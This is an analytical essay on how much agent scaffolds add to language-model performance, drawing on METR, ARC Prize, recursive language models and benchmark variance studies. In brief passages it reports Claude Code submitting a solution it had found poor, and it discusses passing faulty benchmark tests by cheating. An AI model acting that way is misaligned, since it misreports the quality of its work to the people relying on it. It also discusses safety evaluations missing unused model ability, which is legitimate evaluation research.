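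This obstacle was a serious possibility in 2024. Herd himself mentioned research from October 2023 showing that models at the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning, and he thought GPT-4 might be slightly too weak for scaffolds of this kind. But the same dependence means that a better model can remove the obstacle. In the example, a new model that can notice its mistakes raises the chance that at least one route works from 40% to over 99%.

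Another gap in Herd's argument is that the abilities models lack are not alternatives to one another, as the routes are. He listed memory for events, management of their own work and continuous learning, among others. If an agent needs all three, and each has an independent 83% chance of being solved, the chance of getting all three is about 58%. He could reply that the abilities help one another, since an agent that learns and reflects can work around its remaining weaknesses. In any case, he agreed that the difficulties lengthen expected timelines and claimed only that very short ones can't be ignored, which even the 40% in the example is enough to support.

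### Voyager

Two early results gave this side stronger evidence than base rates. The first came in May 2023, within weeks of AutoGPT's release. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make progressively better tools. GPT-4 gets a text description of the character's situation, not an image of the screen, and writes short programs that control the character.

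The scaffold has three main parts. The first prompts GPT-4 to propose a next task that suits what the character has and can already do. The second stores every program that works, so later programs can build on it. The third runs each new program, returns any errors and has a second copy of GPT-4 check whether the task is complete. If four rounds of corrections don't help, the agent moves on to another task.

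Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. It needed 6 rounds on average to make a wooden tool, while a version of AutoGPT that the researchers adapted to Minecraft needed 92. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, and it did so in one of three runs.

The researchers then removed or replaced one part at a time.

| Change to Voyager | Effect on items found |
|---|---|
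| Random tasks in place of suitable ones | 93% fewer |
| No check on whether a task is complete | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs in place of GPT-4 | About 82% fewer |
| No store of working programs | Progress levels off in the later stages |

On these figures, the scaffold mattered about as much as a generation of models. They probably overstate the scaffold's effect a little, since random tasks may be worse than no guidance. This kind of experiment also shows only that Voyager depends on its parts, not how much it would gain from better ones.

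The most encouraging result for the engineering view was that Voyager's stored programs also worked in another agent. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at four new tasks in a fresh world, but succeeded in 4 of 12 when it could use those programs. If developers can reuse parts like this, they don't have to start each new project from scratch.

One sceptic had spent a while looking for a fair task on which a scaffold did better than a good prompt, and accepted Voyager as an example. The sceptic still suspected that OpenAI would build such an agent mostly by training the model to do the job, with only a little scaffolding.

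### Greenblatt's 2,048 programs

Each of Chollet's puzzles has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. His software ran every program on the example grids, had the model debug the most promising failures, and chose its answers from the programs that fitted the examples best.

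ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's contest, published the verified scores in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Greenblatt's system solved 42% of the public puzzles and 43% of a less exposed set, while GPT-4o alone solved 9% and 5%. He got this result the month the contest opened, which shows how quickly one person can build a scaffold when there is a good way to check the results.

The comparison favours the scaffold, because GPT-4o alone had one try and Greenblatt's system had thousands. The puzzles also make it easy to check candidate programs, since a wrong program usually fails on the examples. Plain search without a language model can also do surprisingly well. A program from 2020 solved 39% of the public puzzles, though it fell to 17% on the less exposed set, where Greenblatt's score held up. Chollet and colleagues mention another such program that scored 40% on the private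 puzzles.

Sampling more programs would not have taken Greenblatt much further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that each doubling of the number of programs raised his score by roughly the same amount, and estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Going from his 2,048 programs to that number takes more than 15 doublings and would add about 42 points, which is less than three points per doubling. Chollet and colleagues estimate that this would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Such small gains are what the plateau claim predicts for a scaffold that can improve only by making more attempts.

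A better model reached 85% first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. Egg Syntax had given only a 10% chance that language models would reach 85% entirely on their own before systems like Greenblatt's did.

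## The case that better models make the pace of scaffolding unimportant

Six months after Greenblatt built his scaffold for Chollet's puzzles, o3 did far better without it. Some people think this is the usual pattern, in which developers write software to work around a weakness in the current model and then the next model doesn't have that weakness. On this view, a scaffold only brings forward what the next model would have done anyway, so AI progress would be delayed little even if good scaffolds took ten years to develop instead of two.

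### How training absorbs a scaffold

This view relies on absorption, in which training builds into the model something a scaffold once supplied, such as step-by-step reasoning.

Step-by-step reasoning began in 2022 as a prompting method called chain of thought. Software could also ask the model for ten solutions and take the most common answer, or call the model again to look for mistakes in its first answer. All of this was outside the model, so the benefit disappeared when the prompt changed.

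The next step was reinforcement learning. In outline, developers give a model many problems with known answers and have it write several attempts at each. A program grades the final answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. If checking a line of algebra tends to produce right answers, the model learns to do it more often, without developers having to specify that habit.

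A model trained this way, such as o1-preview, reasons at length without being told to, so the old prompt adds almost nothing and developers can delete it. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 60% with a scaffold, while its successor solves 80% alone and 81% with the same scaffold. The scaffold's contribution has dropped from 20 points to 1. The planning agents fit this pattern, since they raised GPT-5-mini's average by 15 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by almost nothing.

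Some parts of a scaffold can't go into the model. Training can teach a model when to run tests and what to do if they fail, but another program still has to run them. Training also can't give it permission to spend money or tell it the contents of a file that changed this morning. This kind of training also depends on grading the model's attempts, which is much easier for algebra than for a business plan.

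### What OpenAI's training added to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that compared the effects of training and scaffolding on a model's capabilities. METR wanted to know how much more capable, and so more dangerous, a model might become if people kept working on it after a safety test.

The researchers started with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. They put it in a basic scaffold with a short prompt and tools for running commands and Python code. They then replaced the model with the first public version of GPT-4, and later with the June 2023 update, while keeping the scaffold essentially the same.

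Next they kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three stages. First they switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools. Then they added tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and structuring the reasoning. In the last stage, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. They also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four scaffolds.

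The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, server repairs, rough numerical estimates and questions that required web searches. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 GPT-4, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 GPT-4, METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

METR reports that OpenAI's training produced a gain of 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work produced a gain of 8 points, which was not statistically significant, despite what it calls "nontrivial effort".

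The better scaffold may have had a real effect even though the result isn't significant. If we treat the margins of error as independent, it could have added anything from nothing to about 16 points. By the same calculation, OpenAI's contribution was at least 19 points, so training probably added more than the scaffold on these tasks.

The researchers spent only a day or two on the prompt for the raw model, which may make OpenAI's contribution look too large. On the other hand, they left out many obvious techniques and could fine-tune models only through OpenAI's public service. Question answering and estimation also made up about 55% of the weight, and scaffolding probably helps less with those than with long tasks. METR expected that there was still plenty of room for improvement.

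The experiment also weakens Ruthenis's claim that a naive AutoGPT setup would have brought out any real autonomy in a model. METR ran an August 2023 version of AutoGPT on the same tasks, and it did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. So AutoGPT's failures were partly due to the scaffold, and a simpler loop would have been a fairer test of the model.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

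By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their coding agents, and people doubted that METR's general-purpose scaffolds still allowed a fair test of models' abilities. That February, METR therefore compared its scaffolds with the companies' agents on its time-horizon tests.

One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a bare loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. The other, Triframe, makes several model calls before each action. One call produces a strategy, several more produce possible actions, and further calls rate those actions so that the scaffold can carry out the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is a loop that can also start other agents to search code or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and their makers have tuned them to their own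 models.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Product | How often the product did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from bootstrapping, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code and ReAct each came out ahead in about half of the resamples, and Triframe came out ahead of Codex in about 85%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

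Time horizon estimates are imprecise, so a test like this could miss a moderate advantage. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Running two scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty. METR had also tried Codex with that model, and Claude Code with two earlier Anthropic models, and had seen no major improvements.

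The products may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was none. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought a few changes to the prompts, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might help moderately. It also thought a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better there, but doubted this would more than double the horizon. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result for Claude Code.

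This experiment suggests that once a model like Opus 4.5 has a loop, tools and a record of what has happened, more elaborate software adds little on well-defined tasks. It doesn't show that a model can do without a scaffold, because ReAct already supplies all three. The choice of scaffold may still matter somewhat, since in preliminary results Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

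Much larger tasks may not need elaborate scaffolds either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes agents with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds completing programming tasks that would take people months to years. In one, Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself. These are also the tasks where models can most easily absorb what scaffolds do, because a program can check the results.

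### The argument about unused ability

METR's results came up in a 2025 online argument about whether much of what models can do was going unused. The person who started the argument thought it was, because companies were rushing to train new models before they understood the ones they had. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities people later found in it. The poster called the unused ability an overhang and worried that safety tests would miss it.

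One participant thought the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach. Using vastly more computation on each task might give results 6 to 12 months earlier, but would be too expensive to be practical.

Another participant said METR had gained little from its own work compared with waiting six months for an AI company to improve its training. The participant took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold available three years later would not have changed METR's results drastically. By the participant's figures, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with more support.

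The poster replied that products like Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that building coding agents isn't METR's business. The other participant answered that companies advertise SWE-bench scores for new models but not for these products. If better scaffolds could raise scores on such tests by more than a new generation of models does, the people building the scaffolds would probably have noticed.

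This is a good argument about SWE-bench and METR's tasks, which are similar, but it doesn't easily apply to messier work. A third participant thought that many of the mistakes agents made when running a simulated vending business or using ordinary websites happened because developers hadn't put in enough effort. They guessed that people had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code's scaffold as on the scaffolds for those experiments. After a Claude model ran a small shop badly, Anthropic had written that better prompts and easier business tools could probably fix many of its mistakes.

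Someone objected that models are generally worse at using a computer screen than at writing code, so more mistakes in screen tasks needn't mean that anyone has neglected the scaffold. The third participant acknowledged that Claude had both more training and better software for coding, so we can't tell from the comparison which made the difference. If it was mostly the training, absorption could improve messy work too once companies train models for it.

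A sceptic asked the poster to name a task that current models failed at but could do with a general scaffold. The poster named methods, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, but no task. The poster said people had learned a great deal about using models in the previous three years and would learn more in the next three. The sceptic had watched models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code, and thought the cause was limited intelligence, which a scaffold could only partly make up for.

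### Zhang's recursive language models

Alex Zhang, a researcher at MIT, has since produced the kind of example the sceptic asked for. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), he accepts that betting on better models over better software was right for the first half of the decade. He now expects the opposite bet to be the right one, because models have become so good that the usual ways of using them waste much of their ability. He isn't predicting the end of scaling, but he thinks researchers have concentrated so much on models that they have little except "vibes" for comparing Claude Code with Codex.

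He also objects to the usual meaning of "language model". The term used to mean any probabilistic function from text to text, and a scaffold that takes in text and returns text fits that definition as well as a neural network does. Zhang therefore thinks the language models of the near future will be what people now call scaffolds. In April 2026, Zhang, Li and Khattab made the claim about unused ability more bluntly in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, writing that models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities.

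His main example is the recursive language model, a scaffold for input that is too long or too dense for one call. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's text as a variable in a running Python session instead of putting it in the model's context. The model receives only a short description of the text, such as its length, its first few words and how to access the rest. It then writes code to examine the text, and that code can call a language model on any piece of it. The scaffold runs the code, keeps the results as variables and gives the model only a short part of what the code prints. This repeats until the code has stored a final answer.

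Suppose someone has 1,000 customer messages and wants a list of every pair that complains about the same fault. There are 499,500 possible pairs. In a single call, the model would have to keep track of all of them and write the list token by token. A recursive model can instead write code that makes 1,000 short calls, one to label each message, and then compares the labels. Many other agents can also delegate work, but they have to write each request separately, so they can delegate only a few tasks.

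Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on four kinds of task. CodeQA consists of questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers are scattered over 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling and counting nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires finding pairs of entries, as in the example above. The alternatives they tested included an agent that summarises the text whenever its context fills up, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with the text in a file.

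| Task | GPT-5 alone | Summarising agent | OpenCode with a file | Recursive scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

For the first two tasks, putting the text in a file was enough, and OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive scaffold. The pairs task is the best evidence for Zhang's view, because GPT-5 failed it even though the input was only about 32,000 tokens long and the model can take 272,000. But much of the improvement came from working through code and variables rather than from recursion, since a version whose code could not call a language model still scored 43.9.

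Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, tried the same scaffold on 500 problems that consist of many connected steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them without the scaffold and 50.6% with it, but its maths score fell from 26% to 5.6%. According to the records, the model kept trying brute-force calculations that crashed the session, and rarely checked the answers from its sub-calls. Claude Code read the records overnight and wrote a page of advice, and with that advice the score rose to 65.6%. Similar advice didn't help GPT-5.2 without the scaffold.

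This last figure probably overstates how much the scaffold would help on new problems, because Claude Code had read failures from the same test before it wrote the advice. About four-fifths of the gain over GPT-5.2 alone also came from chess and logic, where a short program can handle much of the problem. The gains in maths and computer science were about six points each. Still, the model could already use such programs without being retrained.

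### When the scaffold helps less

The recursive scaffold doesn't help every model. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran it with two open models on part of OOLONG. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, while Kimi K2's fell from 86.6% to 60%. We would expect this under absorption, since Kimi K2 could already handle long inputs and had little to gain from the scaffold.

The test used only 20 questions per condition, in a single run, so Kimi's drop amounts to about five questions. DeepSeek scored 0% partly because it wrote long explanations instead of the short replies the test required, even though it had found answers. Similarly, some of Kimi's answers inside the scaffold were marked wrong because it returned a line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. Either training or a few lines of software could probably fix this kind of mistake.

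Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*. They replaced the simple sub-calls with complete agents that had their own files and tools. On a larger sample of OOLONG tasks, GPT-5 scored 81.4% with the new scaffold, against a published 71.8% for GPT-5 in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.8% with the new scaffold. They take this as a sign that a better model and a better scaffold reinforce each other, but they give no score for Sonnet 4.5 in Codex. That score might be high enough that the new scaffold added less for Sonnet 4.5 than it did for GPT-5, so the result is compatible with absorption.

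Zhang himself wants to train models to use his scaffold. He and his colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working inside the scaffold. The small model then ran more than three times as fast in the scaffold, and its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, although the training examples came from an unrelated set. Prime Intellect, a company that has made recursive models a major part of its research, plans to use reinforcement learning to teach models to manage their own context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, from September 2026, also treats recursion as a skill to learn. It describes models that open a separate context for a subproblem and bring back only the answer.

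So Zhang's view and absorption can both be right, because the Python session stays outside the model while the judgement about how to divide a problem moves into its weights. Zhang and Khattab expect to guide models with written advice at first and remove it gradually during training. The remaining disagreement is about how much people can get from today's models before they learn that judgement. On tasks like the pairs, it seems to be a lot.

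### If absorption is right

The lag claim is much weaker if training can give models the same ability. Suppose a scaffold that lets agents manage month-long projects would be ready in 2028, and training would let models do without it in 2029. If the scaffold slips to 2033, agents still get the ability in 2029, so a five-year slip delays the ability by only one year. A scaffold that arrives early helps only until training catches up, which took about two years for step-by-step reasoning and six months for Chollet's puzzles.

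This argument assumes that training doesn't have to wait for the scaffold. To learn by trial and error on long tasks, a model needs a loop and tools to practise with, and Zhang and Khattab's plan also depends on good advice in the early stages. A simple loop may be enough, given how well ReAct did. Work that nobody can mark reliably is a harder problem, because training has little to reward. The lag claim is still fairly strong for that kind of work.

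Absorption also explains why the gains from scaffolds might level off (the plateau claim), since each new model already does part of what scaffolds used to add.

The shortfall claim may still be true, but its defenders would have to argue that current models cannot learn some necessary ability from any data and rewards that developers can provide. Ruthenis's complaint about contrived scaffolds then matters much less than his claim that models only learn templates. Zhang's small model is minor evidence against the second claim, since what it learned from one set of tasks carried over to four others. But all four were puzzles about long texts with answers that a program could mark.

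## How much a scaffold adds to the same model

The most direct way to measure what a scaffold adds is to run the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and compare the scores. METR compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex in this way and found no significant difference. In other tests, a model solved two or even four times as many tasks in one scaffold as in another.

The lag claim depends partly on how much a scaffold adds to a model's performance, because the late arrival of a scaffold that adds little would cause little delay. The plateau claim depends more on whether the gain from scaffolds shrinks as models improve.

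### Where the scaffold made a large difference

Some of the largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models on the same tests, often putting each model in more than one scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites the leaderboard's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened part of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the repair jobs in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini dropped by nearly 48 points. The test has only 50 jobs, so luck can easily move a score by 7 points, but it can't explain gaps this large.

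The generalist scaffold has the model take every action, even a web search, by writing Python code. This seems to be a bad design for repairing software. These gaps therefore show how much a poor scaffold can lower a model's performance, not how much it could improve if a good scaffold were replaced with a better one.

A scaffold made for a specific test isn't always the best one for that test. CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code, comes with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, and that the best models in CORE-Agent were not the best in Claude Code. The paper suggests that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, though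 the data aren't enough to establish this.

Claude Code also helped Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair jobs. The model solved 45.9% of them in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in the standard scaffold.

The scaffold can make a large difference for the strongest models too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives two scores from the same day on ARC Prize's newest set of puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The higher score is more useful for forecasting what AI can do, because people who want the best results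 from Astra will use those features.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

In May 2026, Yunbei Zhang of Tulane University and colleagues made a general claim from cases like these. Their "Binding Constraint Thesis" is that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the choice between models of similar ability.

Their theoretical argument treats an agent as a feedback system with the scaffold as its controller. The model receives only what the scaffold passes to it, so recovery from an error depends on how soon the scaffold detects the error and what information it then gives the model. They conclude that a better model makes fewer errors, but that upgrading the model doesn't improve the response to an error, which is a property of the scaffold.

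The last step is overstated. In the run that fixed auth.ts, the scaffold only passed on the test failures, and the model worked out what to do about them. With the same scaffold, a better model would have handled those failures better.

Their experiment is more informative. They chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and ran each in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task. The minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long context. The improved scaffold selected relevant context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

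| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, Zhang and colleagues found 7.8 times as much variance between scaffolds as between models, where variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

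They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Some of the swaps may be luck, because each involved at least one lead of 2.5 points or less, which is five runs out of 200.

### Where it made little difference

Dan, Da and colleagues found almost the opposite in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026). They had revised SWE-bench Pro because many of its tasks rejected correct solutions or gave away the answer. They repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. They then ran three open models on all 642 in three scaffolds, once per task.

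| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 barely changed across three scaffolds that differ quite a lot. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't have that time limit.

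Dan and colleagues attribute 31.7% of the variance in results to differences between tasks, 2.65% to the model and 0.29% to the scaffold. Another 0.36% comes from particular models doing better in particular scaffolds, and the remaining 65% is variation between runs that none of these factors explains. The scaffold did affect token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

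DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also compares one model in eight scaffold configurations. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, the scores ranged from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-swe-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, they ranged from 84.1% in Codex to 90.6% in the minimal mode of DeepSeek's own scaffold. The minimal mode scored higher than the standard mode on both tests, which fits METR's finding that more elaborate software doesn't necessarily help.

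The 8.7-point range on DeepSWE is less than half of the gain of about 20 points that the new model made over DeepSeek's previous Flash model, which scored 54.4%. But Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all scored between 66.9% and 74.0%, so choosing a different scaffold could move DeepSeek's model from below all four to above them.

The result may also not hold for other models, because DeepSeek trained this one on many kinds of tools and instructions so that it would work in unfamiliar scaffolds. The company ran the comparison itself.

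### How the choice of scaffolds changes the answer

The scores below, for two hypothetical models A and B, show how the scaffold can account for most of the variance in one experiment and almost none in another.

| | Crude loop | Good scaffold 1 | Good scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| Model B | 44% | 66% | 66% |

A variance decomposition splits the spread in scores into a part for each cause. For the crude loop and good scaffold 1, the four scores average 52.5. The crude loop averages 42 and the good scaffold 63, each 10.5 points from the overall average, so the scaffold's part is 10.5², or 110.25. The models average 50 and 55, each 2.5 points from the overall average, so the model's part is 2.5², or 6.25.

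The small remainder is the interaction, which measures whether a scaffold helps one model more than another. If the two effects just added up, model A would score 52.5 − 10.5 − 2.5 = 39.5 in the crude loop. It actually scores 40, and the other three scores also differ from their additive predictions by half a point, so the interaction is 0.5², or 0.25.

We can then do the same sum for the two good scaffolds.

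| Scaffolds compared | Part due to the model | Part due to the scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude loop and good scaffold 1 | 5.4% | 94.4% | 0.2% |
| Good scaffolds 1 and 2 | 92.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The models differ by five points on average in both rows. Only the scaffolds have changed, but the scaffold's share drops from 94.4% to 3.7%. Adding a much weaker third model would also lower the scaffold's share, because it would raise the model's share without making any scaffold less useful.

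The two real experiments differ in their choice of both scaffolds and models. Zhang and colleagues included a deliberately bad scaffold and chose models that were nearly equal. Dan and colleagues compared three working scaffolds, and one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the other two. Applying Zhang and colleagues' ratio to both tables of scores shows how much these choices matter.

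| Scores included | Variance between scaffolds | Variance between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without the minimal scaffold | 9.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Dan and colleagues, all | 3.7 | 16.8 | 0.2 |
| Dan and colleagues, without Inkling | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two ratios differ by a factor of about 35 across all the scores, but by only about four without one bad scaffold and one weak model. The remaining difference is hard to interpret, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by at most two points in any scaffold, and each score has a standard error of about a point. SWE-Bench Pro V2 therefore doesn't refute the Binding Constraint Thesis, which applies only to models of similar ability, but it does show that the ratio of 7.8 doesn't hold for scaffolds in general.

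The figure of 0.29% also makes the effect look smaller than it is. Dan and colleagues split the variance of individual runs, and each run either succeeds or fails, so luck and task difficulty account for most of it. If a scaffold raised the success rate on every task from 50% to 60%, most employers would find the improvement valuable, but it would account for only about 1% of the variance in individual runs.

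The test also leaves little room for a scaffold to help GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which fail fewer than 5% of the tasks in every scaffold. Dan and colleagues separated out 51 hard tasks. On those, Inkling solved 21 (41%) in Pi and 32 (63%) in OpenCode, a range of 22 points, compared with 7.5 points on the full test. The scaffold mattered much less for the stronger models. Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 of the hard tasks, depending on the scaffold, and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44.

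### The leaderboard as a whole

Gundlach and colleagues used a larger set of results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 18 models and eight tests of coding, web browsing, science and other work. For each test, the leaderboard typically ran each model in the generalist scaffold and in one made for that test.

They first converted each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, because raising a score from 94% to 95% is usually harder than raising it from 54% to 55%. They then predicted the scores from the test and the cost of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation. When they separately added the model and the scaffold to this prediction, the scaffold improved it more.

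Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the best cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given performance about tenfold a year, so this saving is equivalent to about two years of progress. On a test of scientific programming, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, it helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds.

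Two features of the analysis favour scaffolds. Most of the comparisons use the generalist scaffold as the baseline, and GPT-5 scored 12% in it. The analysis also accounts for cost before it looks at models. Stronger models often cost more to run, so some of their advantage is attributed to cost instead of to the model.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 individual runs from the same leaderboard and reached a more cautious conclusion. Their method allows for some models and scaffolds being especially good at particular tasks. Across all the tests, they found about even odds that performance varied more between models than between scaffolds.

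They did find an 84% probability that the choice of scaffold affects which tasks get solved more than the choice of model does. Two scaffolds can have the same average score while solving different tasks. In that case, an agent that chose the right scaffold for each task might score higher than any one scaffold, but a comparison of average scores would not show this.

The scaffold affects the ranking of models more on some tests than on others. Hardy and colleagues measure this on a scale where 1 means that models rank the same under two scaffolds. They estimate 0.85 for CORE-Bench and 0.15 for a web-browsing test, though the web-browsing value could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. Adding tasks would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of these tests used only two or three scaffolds.

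### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less for later models. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. Scores for the much later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of about four points.

The second range mixes two models, so some of the variation may come from the models rather than the scaffolds. Its scores are also close to the highest the benchmark allows. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tests without cheating, the highest score possible without cheating would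 be about 84%.

Relative to that maximum, a better scaffold removed about 40% of the failures it could have removed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 of 50 points) and about 42% for the Opus models (4.4 of 10.4 points). This calculation is rough, because a model could pass a faulty test by remembering the original solution. But it suggests that the gain from better scaffolds may have shrunk entirely because scores are nearing the maximum.

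Other comparisons on the same test are less clean. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues, which found that better use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score from 33% to 62.2%. Zhang and colleagues cite later gaps of up to 11 points for GPT-5, 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 14 to 16 for Grok 4. These are smaller but still substantial, and they come from different sets of scaffolds.

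Starace, an independent researcher, tested the question more directly in June 2026. Before collecting data, he registered the prediction that scaffolds would matter less for the strongest models. He used GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require searching the web, reading files and working through several steps. The study covered 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each.

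He compared three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, the bare loop. The second used separate calls to the model to plan the job, carry out each part and rate the progress. The third had the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, counting runs that hit a software defect as failures |
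|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap shrank steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner and rater, the largest gap in the study. Opus 4.7 already scored 83% in ReAct on the easier questions, which left little room for a better scaffold to improve its score.

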